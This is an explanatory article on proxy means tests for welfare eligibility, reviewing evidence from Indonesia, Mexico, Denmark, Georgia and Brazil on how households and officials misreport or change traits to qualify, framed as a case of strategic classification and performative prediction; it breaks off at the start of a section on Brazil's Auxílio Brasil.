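# How households respond to welfare eligibility formulas, and what this implies for performative prediction

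## How poverty scores decide who gets benefits

A proxy means test is a formula that predicts a household's income or consumption from easily observed traits, such as what its roof is made of, how many children it has and whether it owns a refrigerator. Governments in many low- and middle-income countries use such formulas to decide which families receive cash transfers, subsidized health insurance or scholarships. A household qualifies when the prediction falls below a cutoff. Chile was the first country to adopt the method, in 1980 (Coady, Grosh and Hoddinott, *Targeting of Transfers in Developing Countries*, 2004). It has since spread across Latin America and to Armenia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Burkina Faso, among other countries.

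Because money depends on the recorded traits, people have reasons to change them. A family may hide its television before the interviewer arrives, or put off buying one. An interviewer may record a household as poorer than it is, and a mayor may lower the scores of likely supporters. Two areas of machine learning theory study this kind of problem in general. Strategic classification studies how to choose a decision rule when people will respond by changing their traits to get a better decision, even though the change takes effort or money. In performative prediction, using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. A poverty formula is an example if families stop reporting televisions because owning one counts against them, and the next round of data then shows fewer televisions in homes that are no poorer than before.

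### Why governments predict income

A government can compare a household's recorded income with an eligibility limit if most people work for firms that report wages to the tax office. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022) reports that Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, among others, run most of their social assistance this way. Few poorer countries can, because their workers are mostly small farmers, casual laborers and the self-employed, whose earnings no employer reports. *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) cites estimates that 87.5 percent of employed people in Indonesia and 79 percent in Peru earn less than the income tax threshold.

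A government could ask people what they earn, as India does for some of its assistance, but most governments expect that too many people would lie. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2024) use a small model in *Social Protection in the Developing World* to show that the difficulty arises because some people are more willing to lie than others. If everyone were equally reluctant to lie, everyone would understate their income by a predictable amount, and the government could add that amount back. Because willingness varies in practice, a program that relies on self-reports moves money from reluctant liars to willing ones. The government may therefore do better to give some weight to its own estimate, such as a proxy means test, even if that estimate is noisy.

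### From a sample survey to a cutoff

Building a poverty score begins with a sample survey that measures each household's consumption and records its traits. Measuring consumption is slow and expensive, so the sample is small relative to the population. Kidd and Wylde (2011), in *Targeting the Poorest*, put the usual size at 2,000 to 10,000 households. Statistical agencies normally run these surveys for research, with no benefit at stake, so respondents have little reason to lie.

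Analysts then fit a regression, which finds the weights that best predict consumption from the traits. Coady and colleagues want traits that are few enough to collect from perhaps a third of the population, easy to observe, and hard for a household to manipulate to get into a program. The Indonesian and Peruvian formulas that Hanna and Olken reconstructed still contain 82 and 72 variables. Analysts usually predict the logarithm of consumption, so each weight corresponds to a percentage change in predicted consumption. In a sample set of weights that Grosh and colleagues print, piped water inside the home has a weight of 0.4471, which raises predicted consumption by about 56 percent. Secondary schooling has a weight of 0.0881, which raises it by about 9 percent.

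These weights describe correlations. Households with an indoor tap tend to be better off, but the tap did not make them so. Grosh and colleagues state explicitly that a proxy means test is used to predict, not to identify causes. The weight on the tap therefore becomes less reliable if the correlation weakens, which can happen as water systems expand or as people learn that having a tap makes them less likely to qualify for benefits.

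The third step is to collect the same traits, without the consumption data, from everyone who might qualify. Some governments take applications at welfare offices. Others send interviewers from door to door, as Indonesia did for its 2015 targeting census, which covered 25 million households with a three-page questionnaire (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020, *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*). A computer applies the weights to the answers and compares each result with the cutoff.

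To show the arithmetic, this example uses an invented formula that predicts monthly consumption per person in dollars. For simplicity, the formula adds dollar amounts, whereas real formulas mostly use logarithms. The example household has two parents and three young children.

| Trait | Weight | This household | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 70 | – | 70 |
| Each child under 15 | −6 | three | −18 |
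| Head finished secondary school | +12 | no | 0 |
| Piped water indoors | +15 | yes | +15 |
| Cooks with gas | +18 | no | 0 |
| Owns a television | +9 | yes | +9 |
| **Predicted consumption per person** | | | **76** |

With the cutoff at 72, the family gets nothing. If the form had shown no television, the family would have scored 67 and received the full benefit. Most developing countries pay every eligible household the same amount, so a few dollars of predicted consumption change a household's benefit only if they move it across the cutoff. In Indonesia and Peru, the decision lasts until the next targeting survey, which takes place about every three years.

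### The two errors

Suppose the family actually consumes 68 dollars a head and the poverty line is also 72. The family is poor, but the program has refused it, which is an exclusion error. An inclusion error is a payment to a household that should not qualify. Both occur even when every answer on the form is true. For example, a breadwinner who loses a job still owns the refrigerator, and a family may live in a large house because it feels obliged to take in relatives.

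Hanna and Olken measured the size of the errors by fitting the formulas on half of each country's survey and testing them on the other half. The traits accounted for between 53 and 66 percent of the variation in consumption. The government can move the cutoff to reduce one error, but this increases the other. To reach 80 percent of the poor households it was targeting, it would also have to pay between 22 and 31 percent of the households above the line. Most of the papers that Banerjee and colleagues cover in their 2024 review found that more elaborate machine-learning methods brought little or no improvement over ordinary regression.

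Kidd and Wylde, critics of the method, report error rates that look far worse. Using survey data from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka, they found errors of 44 to 55 percent for a program covering the poorest fifth of the population, and 57 to 71 percent for one covering the poorest tenth. Part of the gap comes from the narrower programs they tested, since it is harder to pick out the very poorest. Another part comes from the denominator they use for inclusion error. In a population of 100 households, 20 of them poor, a program might pay 20 households, of which only 10 are poor. Kidd and Wylde divide the 10 wrong payments by the 20 households paid and get an inclusion error of 50 percent. Hanna and Olken divide the same 10 by the 80 households that are not poor and get 12.5 percent. Both methods give an exclusion error of 50 percent.

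Researchers still disagree about whether these tests are good policy. Kidd and Wylde argue that a test with errors this large selects people almost arbitrarily and serves to ration a small budget. Hanna and Olken calculate that even a rather inaccurate test helps the poor more than spreading the same budget over everyone, because each payment can be much larger. Grosh and colleagues add that the simpler rules some critics prefer, such as paying everyone in a poor district or every family with small children, are also proxies for poverty, but use one variable instead of dozens. None of these calculations accounts for manipulation, since they rely on surveys whose respondents had nothing to gain from a false answer.

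### Who can change a score

Several people handle a household's poverty score, and *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010), a study of Colombia's score, lists the stages at which it can change.

- Before the interview, the household can move or hide its belongings, or alter what it owns and who lives with it. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families who borrowed and lent children.
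- During the interview, the household can give a false answer. The interviewer can also record something other than what she heard or saw, whether as a favor, for a bribe or from haste.
- At data entry, a clerk can change the answers or type over the final score.
- Afterwards, an official with access to the records can alter them, and a politician can order someone else to do it.

Intermediary manipulation means changes made by interviewers, data staff, officials or politicians. The household may have asked for the change, paid for it, or know nothing about it. One kind of manipulation does not rule out another, and we can't tell from an eligible score in the final database alone who produced it. A family gains one benefit from one altered form, whereas a mayor who controls a town's records can alter thousands of forms and may gain votes.

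A household can respond on its own in two ways. One is misreporting, which changes the recorded answer but not the fact. Banerjee and colleagues (2020) write that in Indonesia one often hears of families who throw a tarpaulin over the television and the motorcycle when they see surveyors coming. The other is a real response, which changes the fact itself, such as selling the television or never buying one.

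Hiding an asset and going without it look identical on the form, but they do different harm. Hiding a television barely affects the family. It may make the program less accurate, though the poor family with a score of 76 would correct an exclusion error by hiding its set. Going without an asset makes the household worse off, and the loss can go beyond comfort if the asset is a cow, a phone or a sanitary toilet. England's window tax of 1696 used windows as a sign of wealth and led people to build dark houses. A proxy means test taxes assets in a similar way, since owning more of them lowers the chance of a benefit. For Indonesia, the 2020 paper puts the implied tax at about 15 percent of additional consumption, if households fully understood the incentives and acted on them. Home visits can uncover a hidden television, but they can't show that a family decided not to buy one.

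### When changing an answer pays

Whether a household does either of these things depends on what it expects to gain and what it would have to give up. A simple rule covers both. The household acts if

benefit × gain in its perceived chance of qualifying > cost of acting + chance of being caught × penalty.

Acting has a manipulation cost, which can include effort and discomfort at lying as well as money. The expected penalty applies only to misreporting, because a family that has really given up its television has not lied.

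Suppose the benefit is 20 dollars a month for the three years until the next census, or 720 dollars in all. For the family, hiding the television is as bad as losing 5 dollars, and doing without one for all three years is as bad as losing 100 dollars.

Most governments keep the formula secret, but anyone who has been interviewed knows the questions. The family can guess that the television counts against it, but it doesn't know the weight or the cutoff, and the television is one of dozens of items. Suppose it believes that a form without a television would raise its chance of qualifying by 5 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.05 × 720 = 36 dollars, which is more than the 5 dollar cost of hiding the television but less than the 100 dollar cost of giving it up, so the family would only expect to benefit from hiding it.

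Now suppose the government publishes the formula. The family can work out that its score is 76, that 9 points come from the television, and that it would certainly qualify without them. The gain is then the full 720 dollars, which is more than either action costs, though hiding the television is still much cheaper.

Hiding the television is worthwhile if a family believes it raises their chance of getting benefits by more than 5/720, which is less than one percentage point. Giving up the television is worthwhile only if the perceived gain exceeds 100/720, or about 14 points. Across the wide range between those values, families misreport what they own but don't change it. Secrecy that keeps the perceived gain in that range is therefore much better at preventing changes in what people buy than at preventing misreporting.

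Checks discourage families from hiding assets by raising the cost of doing so. If a family that hides its television runs a 20 percent chance of a 300-dollar penalty, the expected penalty is 60 dollars and hiding costs 65 in total. That is more than the 36-dollar gain under a secret formula, so hiding is no longer worthwhile. Under the public formula, the same check has little effect. A family that hides its television can expect 0.8 × 720 = 576 dollars for a cost of 65, even if being caught also means losing the benefit. If the penalty rises above 475 dollars and the odds of being caught stay the same, hiding the television becomes more expensive than doing without it, so a family that knows the formula would do better to get rid of it.

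Every term after the benefit on the left-hand side is a belief about the formula, and such beliefs can be far from the truth. Kidd and Wylde cite interviews from Mexico, Nicaragua and Peru in which people attributed their selection or rejection to luck, a lottery or God's will. A family that thinks this way sees no gain from hiding a television, so it wouldn't go to even 5 dollars' worth of trouble to do it.

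## False answers and real changes in what households own

A household that hides its television gives the same answer on the form as one that never bought a television, so telling them apart requires a second source that doesn't depend on the household's word. In Indonesia, researchers got records from electronics retailers and phone companies. In Mexico, program staff visited applicants at home and compared what they saw with what the applicants had reported.

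### Indonesia's experiment with new questions

For their 2020 paper, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the Indonesian government to vary the form used in the 2015 targeting census. Everyone answered the same number of questions, but two questions depended on the province. One asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms in the house, and the other asked about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet. A lottery assigned the television question to 16 of the 34 provinces and the SIM card question to 18, according to *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies*, a summary by the research network J-PAL.

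Families had some reason to take a new question seriously, because officials had held meetings in every village and urban neighborhood to explain that the census would decide who received benefits. Most questions also return from one census to the next, so a family asked in 2015 whether it owned a television could expect to be asked again and might put off buying one.

The researchers measured reported ownership with a separate national survey of about 300,000 households, which included all four questions everywhere. The agencies that choose beneficiaries can't see identifiable answers from it, but a respondent may not know that. To measure real ownership, the researchers used a market research firm's data on monthly sales of flat-screen televisions of 30 inches or more, from retailers with 85 to 90 percent of the market, and phone companies' counts of active SIM cards.

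In March 2016, about six months after the census, households in provinces with the television question were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report a flat-screen television. Only 11 percent of households reported one, so this was a drop of about 15 percent. In repeated simulations of the lottery, chance alone produced a gap this large about 3 times in 1,000. The other three questions had no detectable effect on reported ownership. By March 2017 the television gap had shrunk to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

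Retailers' sales did not fall. The best estimate was a rise of about 5 percent in the provinces with the television question, again indistinguishable from zero. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that sales would have had to drop by 61 percent to lower the number of sets in people's homes by 15 percent in six months, since most of those sets were already there before the census. The data rule out a drop of more than about 4 percent. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, that is about 4 percent of the required fall, so at least 96 percent of the missing televisions were owned but not reported.

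The phone records are much less informative. For December 2015, they are consistent with anything from a fall of about a third in active SIM cards to a rise of about a fifth. The household survey provides better evidence, ruling out a fall of more than 3 percent in reported SIM cards in 2016. People who had given up a SIM card would have had no reason to keep reporting it, so a large real response is unlikely.

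### Why televisions, and how firm the result is

Families did not know the formula, but they may have guessed which item counted most against them. Banerjee and colleagues rebuilt the formula with each new item added and calculated how much denying that item would raise an owner's chance of qualifying. For many households, denying a television would have raised it by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. In the invented example of the previous section, a family that expected a 12-point gain would hide its television but keep it. A television is also easier to hide than a room or a toilet, since interviewers usually walk through the house. SIM cards are easy to hide too, but the average household reported two, so owning one is little evidence of wealth.

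The television result is less secure than it appears from the headline figure. It relies on statistical controls that an algorithm picked from 1,388 measures of what people in each district owned in earlier years. Without those controls, the drop is still statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for testing four questions at once. Because the lottery included only 34 provinces, a few unusual ones can also affect the result a good deal.

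The size of the drop is also a little puzzling. The survey represented the whole population, but the census had reached only about 40 percent of it, after officials screened out richer households. If only the households reached by the census changed their answers, their reported ownership must have fallen by about 4 percentage points, which is a lot for a group that probably owned fewer flat screens than average. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people may have discussed the questions with others, so some households that never saw the form may have changed their answers too.

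More important for policy, the families could not have known how their answers would affect their eligibility, because the formula was secret. Its final version did not use any of the four new questions. Officials did not use the new list of beneficiaries until early 2017, so at the time of the first survey nobody could have learned from a neighbor's rejection that televisions counted. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to being asked about an asset, so it can't show how they would respond to a published weight on it.

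Households might respond strongly. A household that fully understood Indonesia's formula could expect to lose about 15 dollars in benefits for every extra 100 dollars it consumed, which is the implicit tax of about 15 percent described earlier. Banerjee and colleagues compare this with a sales tax of 7.375 percent studied by Chetty and others, who found that shoppers reacted about as much as theory predicts once the tax was posted. The Indonesian tax is about twice as large, but it had not been posted for households to see.

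Because the survey was not linked to eligibility, the experiment did not measure lying on the targeting census itself, where false answers could help a household qualify. But it does show that false answers can spread to surveys where respondents gain nothing from them. Governments use such surveys to estimate poverty rates, and analysts use them to fit poverty formulas. The usual assumption that respondents have no reason to lie is therefore only partly safe once people have learned from a targeting census which questions to worry about.

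### Mexican applicants and their home visits

Mexico's Oportunidades program provides direct evidence on lying in applications. It paid poor families, usually the mothers, if their children attended school and had health checks. Transfers averaged about 30 dollars a month, or about 30 percent of a typical recipient's spending, according to the Wilson Center's *Mexico's Oportunidades*, a summary of a talk by the economists César Martinelli and Susan Parker.

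Martinelli (2009), in *Subsidios condicionales a los pobres*, describes how the program chose families when it expanded into cities in 2002. It advertised widely and opened registration offices for two months. Applicants described their homes and belongings there, and staff calculated a poverty score from the answers. In the following weeks, staff visited the homes of those who had passed, checked the answers and made a final decision.

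Martinelli and Parker (2009) compared the two sets of answers in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*. The economist Chris Blattman gives the fullest public list of their results by item in a blog post, *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I'd thought of*, and reports a sample of more than 100,000 applicants.

| Owners who said they had none | Percent | Non-owners who said they had one | Percent |
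|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83 | Toilet | 39 |
| Truck | 82 | Tap water | 32 |
| Video recorder | 80 | Gas stove | 29 |
| Satellite television | 74 | Concrete floor | 25 |
| Gas boiler | 73 | Refrigerator | 12 |
| Phone | 73 | | |
| Washing machine | 53 | | |

The left-hand figures probably overstate the share of applicants who lied, because staff visited only those who had passed the first screening. Suppose 100 car owners apply. Fifty deny having a car, and all of them pass. The other 50 admit it, and only 10 pass. Staff then visit 60 car owners, 50 of whom (83 percent) lied, though only half of the car owners who applied had lied. The right-hand figures probably understate the share who lied, because people who claimed a toilet they didn't have were more likely to fail the screening and never receive a visit.

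The Mexican rates also cannot be compared directly with Indonesia's 15 percent, because they include every false denial of an item, while the Indonesian figure measures only the change caused by adding one question to a different form.

The right-hand column is harder to explain, because these applicants gave false answers that hurt their own chances. Martinelli and Parker attribute this to embarrassment. In their model, an applicant weighs the expected benefit against her discomfort at lying and her shame at admitting she lacks something. She will claim a toilet she doesn't have if the shame she avoids outweighs the lost chance of a benefit and her discomfort at lying. The rule in the previous section doesn't include shame, so under it telling the truth has no downside.

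Their estimates fit this account. The embarrassment of lacking an item rises in proportion to the share of households that own it, so lacking a toilet is more embarrassing than lacking satellite television. Larger benefits made applicants more likely to deny owning things they had and less likely to claim things they didn't own. Men denied more and exaggerated less than women, and applicants with more schooling exaggerated more.

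A reader of Blattman's post offered a simpler explanation, that people may have understood "Do you have a toilet?" as "Do you have the use of one?" That could account for some of the answers about toilets and tap water, which neighbors often share. It works less well for concrete floors, and it doesn't readily explain why people exaggerated less when more money was at stake, unless they also listened more carefully then. Confusion over wording and embarrassment may both have contributed.

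A home visit could catch a family that had falsely denied owning a car. But a family that lost its place by falsely claiming to have a toilet got no visit, so the program never corrected the mistake, even though the family may have been among the poorest. Martinelli points out that this is difficult to fix by choosing better questions, because the items whose absence best identifies a poor family tend to be the ones that people are ashamed to lack.

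### When the limit is public

Some programs use rules simple enough for anyone to learn. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, originally selected households with thatched roofs. Banerjee and colleagues think such rules may distort behavior more than a secret formula based on 34 housing traits and assets, though their experiment doesn't test this. The closest evidence comes from richer countries, where many programs publish a limit on how much a recipient may own.

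Since 2003, Denmark has paid an annual "old-age check" to pensioners with very little other income. By 2020 the check was worth 18,000 kroner, or around 3,000 dollars. A single pensioner with more than 90,000 kroner in cash, bank accounts and securities at the end of the year loses all of it, so one extra krone of savings can cost 18,000. Banks report balances to the government, so cash is the only part of this wealth that is easy to hide.

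Johannesen, Sæverud and Saez (2025), in *Taxing the Wealth of the Poor*, looked at groups of single, low-income Danes at ages 60 to 64, when they were too young for the check, and again at ages 70 to 74. Adjusted for economic growth, their liquid savings at the threshold were 20 percent lower at the older ages. The gap averaged 10 percent across a wider band around the threshold. Savings far above the threshold were almost identical at the two ages, as one would expect if the asset test, rather than aging, caused the gap.

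The researchers could also check whether people were only pretending to have less. Balances reported by banks clustered below the limit just as strongly as the figures that pensioners could correct. Monthly data from a large bank showed some people withdrawing cash in December, just before the government measured their wealth. But most of the gap lasted all year, so these pensioners really did have less in savings.

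This is a real response of the kind that did not appear in Indonesian television sales. Denmark's public rule is not the only reason for the difference. A Danish pensioner can lower her savings by any amount, whereas a family either owns a television or doesn't. Her savings can also decide her eligibility on their own, while a television is one item among dozens. And because the bank reports her balance, lying is difficult, so spending the money may be the easiest way to qualify, whereas families in Indonesia could hide a television more easily than go without one.

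Time may also matter. The Danish response grew over the years after the program began and was stronger among older pensioners, which Johannesen and colleagues read as a sign that people learned about the rule slowly. The Indonesian sales data end in December 2016, about a year and a half after the census, so they would not show a real response that took several years to develop.

Other published limits have had less visible effects. Johannesen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bosch and others that found no response to an asset test for child benefits in the Netherlands. In the United States, many states relaxed their asset limits for cash welfare after a reform in the mid-1990s. Hurst and Ziliak (2006), in *Do Welfare Asset Limits Affect Household Saving?*, used a long-running household survey to test whether families at risk of entering welfare then saved more. Han and Wu (2026) report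 in *Income vs. Asset Tests in the Safety Net* that the study found no relationship between the limits and saving. They also cite an earlier study by Powers, which found that the limits discouraged saving, and describe the American evidence as mixed. *Do States Benefit From Restricting Safety-Net Eligibility Based on Wealth?* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2017) found only slight differences in household finances between states with and without limits.

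Valetto and Marx (2025) review 22 studies in *Asset Testing in Social Transfer and Welfare Programs in High-Income Countries* and conclude more firmly that asset tests often discourage saving. In one study, households' liquid balances rose by an average of 21 percent after states dropped the asset limit for food assistance. But the review covers only work published from 2014 to 2024, which leaves out Hurst and Ziliak's null result. Valetto and Marx do include a null result by Hamilton, but they caution that her data come from the Great Recession, when poor families were unlikely to build up savings under any rule.

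Much of the American work also relies on what people tell interviewers about their wealth. When a state abolishes its asset limit, reported savings can rise because families save more or because they no longer have a reason to hide what they have. Banerjee and colleagues avoided this problem by going to the retailers.

A limit may also leave most poor people's savings unchanged because they have so little. Valetto and Marx cite an estimate by Cohen and Tavares for older Americans on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Raising the limit for a single person from 2,000 to 7,970 dollars, or abolishing it, would increase the number eligible by only 1.4 to 2 percent. A study that averages over all poor households can therefore miss a large effect on the few near the limit. Even in Denmark, where savings fell by a fifth at the threshold, people with much less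 than 90,000 kroner held about the same amount before and after they became eligible for the check.

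## Households that cluster at the cutoff or split to qualify

The cluster of savings just below Denmark's limit is an example of bunching, an excess of households just on the favorable side of a cutoff. Researchers can detect a response to an eligibility rule by looking for bunching in the program's own records. Lying is only one of several possible causes of bunching.

### How to recognize bunching

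Researchers usually start by counting the households at each score. In a large population the counts change gradually, because families that score 64,900 and 65,100 differ very little. Suppose scores fall into bands 500 points wide and most bands hold about 1,000 households, but the band just below a cutoff holds 1,200 and the band just above it only 800. A researcher fits a smooth curve to the bands farther away and extends it across the cutoff. The curve predicts 1,000 households in each of the two bands, so about 200 households that belonged just above the cutoff seem to have moved below it.

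Researchers can also test only for a jump at the cutoff. They estimate the number of households per point of score just below and just above it, then check whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

Neither method identifies the cause of a cluster. People round their incomes to the nearest 50 or 100, so incomes cluster at a round-number limit even if nobody is thinking about the benefit. A cluster can also remain at an old limit for years, and officials who alter scores cause clusters too. To narrow down the causes, researchers can look at scores from before anyone had a reason to change them, compare cutoffs where different amounts are at stake, or check whether the cluster moves when the cutoff does.

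The absence of bunching doesn't show that every household reported honestly. An Indonesian family that hid its television lowered its score without knowing how close to the cutoff the new score would be. If many families did this, scores would fall across the whole range, and no cluster would form at the cutoff.

### Second interviews in Georgia

The country of Georgia has used a proxy means test since 2015 for its main cash benefit, Targeted Social Assistance. The payment falls in steps as the score rises. These were the monthly amounts from January 2019, when 2.89 lari bought one dollar:

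| Score | Lari per member | Extra lari per child | Total for two adults and two children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30,000 | 60 | 50 | 340 |
| 30,001 to 57,000 | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| 57,001 to 60,000 | 40 | 50 | 260 |
| 60,001 to 65,000 | 30 | 50 | 220 |
| 65,001 to 100,000 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Above 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The benefits agency interviews a family again if the family's circumstances change, for example after a birth, a death or the purchase of a car. A family that thinks its score is wrong can also ask for another interview after a year. In *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) used the records of every interview from April 2015 to June 2019, which include the reason for each repeat visit, and focused on families with children.

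The distribution of families' first scores was smooth across the cutoffs at 57,000, 60,000 and 65,000. Their final scores, after any repeat interviews, bunched just below 65,000, with far fewer families just above it. A density test showed that a drop this sharp would be very unlikely by chance, and it showed no break at the two lower cutoffs. Rounding can't explain the bunching, because it would have produced the same pattern in the first scores.

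The clustering just below the cutoff came from repeat interviews that families requested. About 30 percent of families whose first score was just above 65,000 asked for another interview, compared with about 10 percent of those just below. The rate of repeat interviews started by the agency did not jump at the cutoff. Two versions of the smooth-curve method estimated that 11 to 13 percent of the households expected just above 65,000 were missing from that range in the final scores. A direct count of successful requests gave 12 percent.

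How much a family stands to lose at a cutoff seems to matter. A family of four lost 40 lari a month if its score crossed 57,000 or 60,000, and 120 if it crossed 65,000. Total household income in the group averaged 288 lari. McConnell and Millán-Quijano therefore suggest replacing the large step with several small ones. That would probably remove the cluster, but families near any of the small steps would still gain from a lower score.

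### Manipulation or a justified appeal

McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat a family's request for another interview as an attempt at manipulation. But such requests are legal, and proxy means tests make many errors even when families answer truthfully, so the jump in requests needs closer examination.

Families just above and just below 65,000 had nearly identical first scores and probably had equally good grounds for complaint, so the extra 20 points must come from the difference in money. But that difference would make requests jump at the cutoff among honest families as well as dishonest ones. If an interviewer wrongly recorded a second cow, a family with a score of 65,500 could lose 120 lari a month. A family at 64,500 might lose nothing, because its score would have to drop below 60,000 for it to be paid more. The family at 65,500 also has less to lose if the new interviewer doesn't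 believe it, since it gets only the child benefit.

Even the bunching could arise without any false answers. Suppose 1,000 families score just above 65,000 and 1,000 just below, and that 300 of those above and 100 of those below ask for another interview. Scores depend partly on luck and on changes in circumstances, so most of the 400 get a new score in the surrounding range, about equally often above and below the cutoff. Since 300 families left the upper side and only 100 left the lower one, fewer families end up just above 65,000 than just below it.

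The best evidence of manipulation comes from changes in families' answers. McConnell and Millán-Quijano studied families that had first scored between 65,000 and 70,000, comparing interviews requested by families with those started by the agency. Reported livestock fell more in the requested interviews, while land, buildings and the quality of the house did not. Families also changed their answers about how much of the house they occupied. Animals are easier to hide than land, so one would expect this pattern if families were trying to lower their scores.

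Honest families might also produce the same pattern. Livestock can die or be sold within a year, and a family that has lost a cow has a good reason to ask for a new score. Few families gain or lose a field in that time. The comparison group is not neutral either, because the agency often returns after good news, such as a rise in earnings. McConnell and Millán-Quijano write in their summary that families mainly hid rural assets before the inspection, but they can't tell from their data whether a family hid a cow, sold it or lost it. They had no second source on cows comparable to Indonesia's television sales records.

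The interviewers' judgments don't show whether the extra requests above the cutoff came mostly from families who lied. At each requested interview, the interviewer fills in a nine-point checklist on whether the family's information is reliable, and a bad result suspends all the family's benefits for at least a year. About 45 percent of requests led to a higher payment. Neither the chance of a lower score nor the chance of a bad result jumped at the 65,000 cutoff. If most of the extra requests came from liars, and interviewers could spot them, bad results should have been more common above the cutoff. So either many of those requests were honest or interviewers missed the lies.

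The individual families that responded to the cutoff can't be identified, because some families above it would have asked anyway. But the responders' average traits can be calculated from the size of the jump in each group. They were 24 percent more likely than the average family near the cutoff to own livestock, 39 percent more likely to own a cattle shed or granary, and 20 percent less likely to be in the top third by earnings. McConnell and Millán-Quijano conclude that need drove the manipulation. The same facts are also consistent with a formula that overestimates poor farmers' wealth by counting their animals and sheds, in which case some of the requests corrected exclusion errors.

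McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that manipulation costs about 109,000 lari (38,000 dollars) a month, nearly all of it in higher payments to an estimated 403 additional families. That is 25 percent of what the program initially paid the 4,854 families with scores between 65,000 and 70,000. It is a much smaller share of the whole program's budget, because families in that range initially got only the child benefit, about 91 lari each. They call the estimate a lower bound because it leaves out lost tax revenue. But it also counts every successful request beyond the number expected without the cutoff as a loss, even though a payment that corrects a wrong score is not a loss.

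Their findings about what families did next are much less secure than the bunching. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2022), an earlier draft of the study, reported the same jump in requests and found that men in the families that asked went on to work more. In the 2024 draft, women worked more and men did not. The 2024 draft uses a better method, in which the 57,000 cutoff separates the effect of asking from the effect of starting with a smaller benefit, but it is hard to rely on a result that switches from men to women.

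### A limit that moved in Brazil

Bolsa Família, Brazil's main cash transfer, reached about 14 million households in 2014. Eligibility depended on the income per person that a family reported, not on a proxy means test, even though many Brazilians work without a contract. Interviewers asked about spending and belongings before asking about income, partly to judge whether the income answer was plausible.

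Until June 2014, an adult living alone got 70 reais a month if they reported an income of 70 reais or less, and nothing if they reported more. The government then raised both the benefit and the limit to 77 reais, a change the president had announced on national television in April.

Bergstrom, Dodds and Rios (2023), in *Welfare Analysis of Changing Notches*, could not use a smooth curve to measure the response, because reported incomes clustered heavily at multiples of 50, less heavily at multiples of 10, and also at 60 reais, the limit until 2009. They therefore could not tell from such a curve how many people would have reported exactly 70 reais without the benefit.

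They looked instead at how the clusters changed when the limit moved. They divided incomes into bands of 7 reais and followed the number of adults living alone in each band from 2012 to 2016. The reform gave people who reported 63 reais or less no reason to change their answer, so they used the nine lowest bands to predict what would have happened in the next two without the reform. By June 2016, there were about 49,000 more people than predicted in the band from 70 to 77 reais and about 27,000 fewer in the band from 63 to 70. This suggests that about 27,000 people had moved up from the old limit and the other 22,000 had come down from higher incomes, although some of those 22,000 might not have registered at all under the old rules.

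To test how easily the method could produce such figures by chance, Bergstrom and colleagues pretended that the reform had affected each of 510 combinations of the nine lower bands. The false effects averaged about 4 percent, and none was close to the increase below the new limit, where there were more than four times as many people as predicted. The fall below the old limit was smaller, but still larger than about 98 percent of the false effects. Rounding is also unlikely to explain why tens of thousands of people started reporting incomes between 70 and 77 reais.

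The data don't show how people got below the limit. Some may have understated their income, while others may have worked less or moved to jobs the government could not see. Bergstrom and colleagues designed their calculation of the reform's value so that it would not depend on which of these people did.

### Why gaming need not make a program wasteful

That calculation uses the marginal value of public funds, which is the amount recipients would be willing to pay for a reform divided by its net cost to the government. If the government hands someone 7 reais and the person does nothing differently, the reform is worth 7 reais to the recipient and costs 7, so the ratio is 1. Gaming can lower it, because people give something up in order to qualify. The 2014 reform affected four groups:

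| Income reported | Value to each person, reais a month | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Below the old limit before and after | 7 | 7 |
| Between the two limits before and after | 77 | 77 |
| Moved up from the old limit | 7 to 77 | 7 |
| Came down to the new limit | 0 to 77 | 77 |

The net gain is uncertain only for the last two groups. A person who came down to the new limit gained 77 reais but had a manipulation cost, such as lost wages or the risk of an audit. The cost can't have exceeded 77 reais, or coming down would not have been worthwhile. But if it was almost that much, the government paid 77 reais for almost no net gain.

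A person who moved up from the old limit got 7 reais more and no longer had to keep their actual or reported income as low. Not having to keep it as low was worth at most 70 reais, because the person had accepted the old limit for a benefit of 70. The total gain is therefore between 7 and 77 reais, at a cost of 7.

If everyone who qualified had received the benefit, the reform would have cost about 16 million reais a month. In the worst case, the 77 reais paid to each of the 22,000 people who came down did them no good, so 1.7 million reais were wasted and the ratio of benefits to costs is 0.90. In the best case, each of the 27,000 who moved up gained an extra 70 reais of relief, and the ratio is 1.12. Because of municipal quotas, only about 78 percent of those who reported incomes below the limit were actually paid. This share was similar at every income, so the quotas reduce benefits and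 costs by the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged.

The bounds are close to 1 because few people changed what they reported. About 1.88 million adults living alone would have been below the old limit with or without the reform, and most of the money went to them. Even in the worst case, the reform was worthwhile if the government would rather give these recipients 90 centavos than spend one real on something else. Bergstrom and colleagues calculate that, if an extra real is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, each real spent on the reform did as much good as 1.50 reais spent on equal payments to everyone.

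This is good evidence that a reform can be cheap and useful despite visible bunching, but it does not show that lying in Bolsa Família was harmless. Someone who earned 500 reais and reported no income, both before and after the reform, belongs to the first row of the table. In the ratio, that person's extra 7 reais count as fully worth their cost, because the ratio measures what recipients gain, not whether they are poor. Bergstrom and colleagues rely on other studies for evidence on whether recipients are poor, including one that found that 91 percent of transfers went to the poorer half of the population. Their main estimate covers only adults living alone, who made up 6 percent of beneficiary households, and a change of only 7 reais in the benefit and the limit.

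### Registering relatives separately

Much more money was at stake a few years later. Auxílio Brasil, which replaced Bolsa Família in November 2021, was designed to pay more to families with children. The government then added a minimum of 400 reais a month for each family, whatever its size, and raised this to 600 in August 2022. Bolsa Família returned in 2023 and kept the 600-real minimum.

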